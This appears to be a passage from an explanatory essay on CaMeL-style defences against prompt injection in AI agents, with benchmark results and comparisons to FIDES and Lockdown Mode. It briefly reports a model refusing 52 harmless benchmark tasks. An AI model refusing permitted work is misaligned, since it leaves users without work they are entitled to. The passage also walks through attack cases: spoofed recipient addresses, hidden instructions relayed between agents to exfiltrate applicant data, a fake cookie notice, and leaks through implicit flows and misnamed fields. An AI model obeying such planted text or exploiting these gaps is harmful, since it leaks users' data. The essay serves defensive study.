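Willison had proposed this division of labour in 2023. It is enough to stop a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, because the quarantined model may be misled by the instruction but can't send anything, and the instruction never reaches the privileged model, which could add a message to the plan.

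The division is not enough if the hidden instruction gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would then run as written and send the document to the attacker. CaMeL closes this gap with data-flow tracking. Its interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from a value inherits its tags. The address is therefore tagged as coming from the notes, and the document is tagged with the people allowed to read it.

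Before the interpreter runs the last line, it checks a rule, such as "send a document only to people who may already read it". The attacker's address is not on the list of permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. The rule also helps if the attacker changes the title instead, because Bob can't receive a more sensitive document that he has no right to read.

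The interpreter doesn't check whether the address looks suspicious, so no wording in the notes can change whether it blocks the message. For the same reason, it will also block a legitimate message to Bob's real address if the user has not yet shared the document with him.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. Hidden text can't add an action to the plan, a property that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The rules also limit what the planned actions can do with untrusted or private data. Both protections need the interpreter to work correctly, and the second also needs the rules to be right, but neither depends on a model recognising an attack.

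Hidden text can still influence which part of a plan runs. If the plan includes messaging Bob when the notes mention a cancelled meeting, a false entry in the notes can trigger that message, but not one that the plan doesn't contain.

### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

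*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing design, found a larger loss of usefulness when it reran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the competing design completed 59. The adapter needed to connect CaMeL's code to the benchmark may have caused some of the failures.

Turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). But without those checks, the interpreter in the example above would have sent the document to the attacker's address.

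Peters-Gill and colleagues tested more recent models with no rules turned on, so their results show only the performance lost by planning in advance. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran CaMeL in each agent. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed and the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no protection | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
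|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's task figures leave out 52 harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because AgentDojo looks like a security test.

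CaMeL reduced task completion most on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that were easiest to attack. With CaMeL, they completed only about half as many tasks. The drop was smaller for the newest models, but hardly any of the attacks had worked on them without CaMeL. Strong models may still need CaMeL, because these attacks were fixed in advance, and people in a public competition succeeded against every leading model they attacked.

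The researchers, who include one of CaMeL's designers, conclude that the loss in performance tends to shrink as models improve. Results on their other benchmark, which involves looking after industrial equipment, only partly support this. GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, but Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, a larger drop than GPT-4.1's.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can decide to open another one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model's plan allowed for it. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and the researchers had to add this information to the tools' descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

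### Agents that give work to other agents

The few attacks in the table that got past CaMeL all exploited the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues also demonstrate this gap with a team of three agents. A coordinating agent asks a database agent for details of job applicants, then asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contains a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address.

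The coordinator's planner never reads the database, so its plan is unaffected. But the coordinator then includes the summary in the text of its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so it follows the hidden instruction and adds the email to its own plan. The data reaches the attacker even though each agent follows CaMeL's design.

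The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such team has this weakness if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, works much like a parameterised query. Agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attacks succeeded against it. Fable 5 completed as many tasks with multi-CaMeL as without it, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 73.2% to 66.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 42.3% to 26.8%.

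### Mistakes in the rules and the interpreter

Small mistakes in writing an agent's rules can leave large gaps. *The Same Zero* describes a check on an agent's actions that looked for the destination under "recipient", "to" and a few similar field names. The fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed all three.

An attacker can use a gap like this without persuading anyone. It is also easier to repair than a model's poor judgement, since adding the missing names closes it for good. A safer rule would block any message whose destination the check can't find, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Designers don't always follow this principle. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Microsoft's FIDES, a design similar to CaMeL, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

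The interpreter can have flaws too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking misses some information that leaks when a program takes no action. Suppose a plan changes a value only if the user's bank balance is low. Anyone who sees the value unchanged learns that the balance is not low. CaMeL tags the value as private only when it changes, so it would let the unchanged value out. This leaks one yes-or-no answer, but CaMeL also reruns failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, which could let an attacker extract a longer secret one answer at a time.

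Garby and colleagues therefore built an interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking was correct. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rule checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. CaMeL completed only half as many tasks when it used the same kind of protection. The proof covers the tracking and the enforcement of whatever rules the developer chooses, but not whether those rules are the right ones.

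*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run and searches for an order that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that example to the privileged model, which can add the approval and try again. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

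### When untrusted text has to decide

Some requests can't be planned without reading untrusted text. An agent told to add any meeting invitation to the calendar can plan in advance for emails with and without one, but an agent told to do whatever a manager's latest email asks can't plan anything until it reads the email. The agent can't do the job unless the user decides to trust the manager's emails, and then anyone who gets into the manager's account controls the agent. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem with such designs, because nobody has worked out which of these tasks an agent can do safely.

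Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are an extreme case, because almost every click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write long plans that cover many possible screens. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

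This worked better than one might expect, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts, though a real user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the protected agent because it includes only tasks that the unprotected agent had already completed.

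Long plans also give an attacker more branches to choose from. Most of these plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The model reading the screen gave the position of the advertisement's button, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity did not prevent the click because it was part of the plan. Rules against such clicks are hard to write because a click at a given point on the screen could mean anything. The researchers also tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but versions of the attack got past both. Both checks rely on judging content, so they can be fooled like other checks of that kind.

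### Asking the user

When a rule can't settle a case, CaMeL asks the user, so the decision again depends on a person's judgement. People who see the same question many times a day tend to approve it without reading. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this "user fatigue". Willison adds that it affects careful people too, citing a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

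Asking the user for approval gives the attacker an opening that the rest of the design removes. The assistant might ask whether to send the document to an address that differs from Bob's by one letter. If an agent asks too often, users will probably approve its requests without checking them, and some will turn the checks off altogether, as the German machine operators did with guards that kept interrupting their work.

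Better data-flow tracking can reduce the number of questions. If a document is marked as public, the interpreter can send it anywhere without asking. Microsoft gives this as one of its reasons for adopting the technique. Its *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for the company's programming assistant GitHub Copilot CLI and for other agent software.

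### From research to products

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's version, FIDES, as a research design. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content from tool to tool. On May 20, 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents.

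One of Microsoft's examples is a programming assistant with access to both public and private code. An outsider posts on a public page, asking for information from the private code. While handling the page, the assistant copies that information into a public comment. A rule against writing private data to a public page would prevent this even if the assistant was fooled.

FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time while the software hides untrusted results from it. This is more flexible than CaMeL's single plan but can use far more tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted both designs to operate a screen, the CaMeL-based version used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES-based version used about 30 times as many.

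OpenAI has taken a simpler approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. It turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research and several other features, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. A hidden instruction on a page can still mislead the model, but the model has far fewer ways to send out the user's data.

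Lockdown Mode doesn't track data or need detailed rules, so it is easier to get right than CaMeL. But it removes much of what makes an agent useful, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. Microsoft's release of FIDES isn't evidence that many developers use it, because they have to turn it on and decide on the rules. Parameterised queries were similarly available for two decades while programmers went on writing code without them.

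### Few tests against adaptive attackers

Researchers have tested most of these designs only against fixed attacks, and the same kind of testing made many filters look more effective than they were. Progent checks every tool call against permissions that a language model writes and updates. Narisetty and colleagues used an adaptive attack to try to persuade that model to loosen the permissions. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent in place.

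This is weak evidence that Progent is robust, because the test used one handwritten attack on a small model, and making the injected request sound routine may also have made the agent less likely to act on it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%.

There are better reasons to expect designs like CaMeL to hold up. Rewording an instruction doesn't help an attacker if the instruction never reaches the planner. Attackers have to find a missing rule, a branch they can exploit, a flaw in the interpreter or a tired user. People do find these, as the history of eBPF shows, but each is a specific fault that a developer can look for and repair.

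### Judging content and restricting actions

CaMeL does not fit well with the claim that protections around a model are weak and built-in ones are strong. It does not change the model's weights, and a developer can replace the model without redesigning the protection. Like the reference monitor, it is both external and structural. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, classifies CaMeL by what it does, grouping it with defences that constrain an agent's behaviour and treating text filters and model training as separate approaches.

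Combining that distinction with the question of location gives four kinds of protection:

| | Judges content | Restricts what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Around the model** | Filters | Permissions, CaMeL, Lockdown Mode |
| **In the model** | Refusal training | Knowledge left out of training |

An attacker can search for wording that gets past a filter or a trained refusal. Limits on an agent's permissions or knowledge don't fail in this way, but they aren't always practical.

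CaMeL still relies on judgement in places. The privileged model has to interpret the user's request, and a person has to decide which rules make sense, but the design has them do this before any untrusted text arrives. Approval requests are one of its weaker points because they require judgement after that text has arrived.

CaMeL also does nothing to stop a user who wants help with a crime, like the attackers in Talos's logs, because its privileged model treats the user's request as trusted. That includes any text the user pastes in, even if a stranger wrote it.

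CaMeL also does not protect the content of an answer. If someone hides false information in a report and the user asks for a summary, the quarantined model may repeat it, and no rule about actions applies because the assistant has only displayed text. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem.
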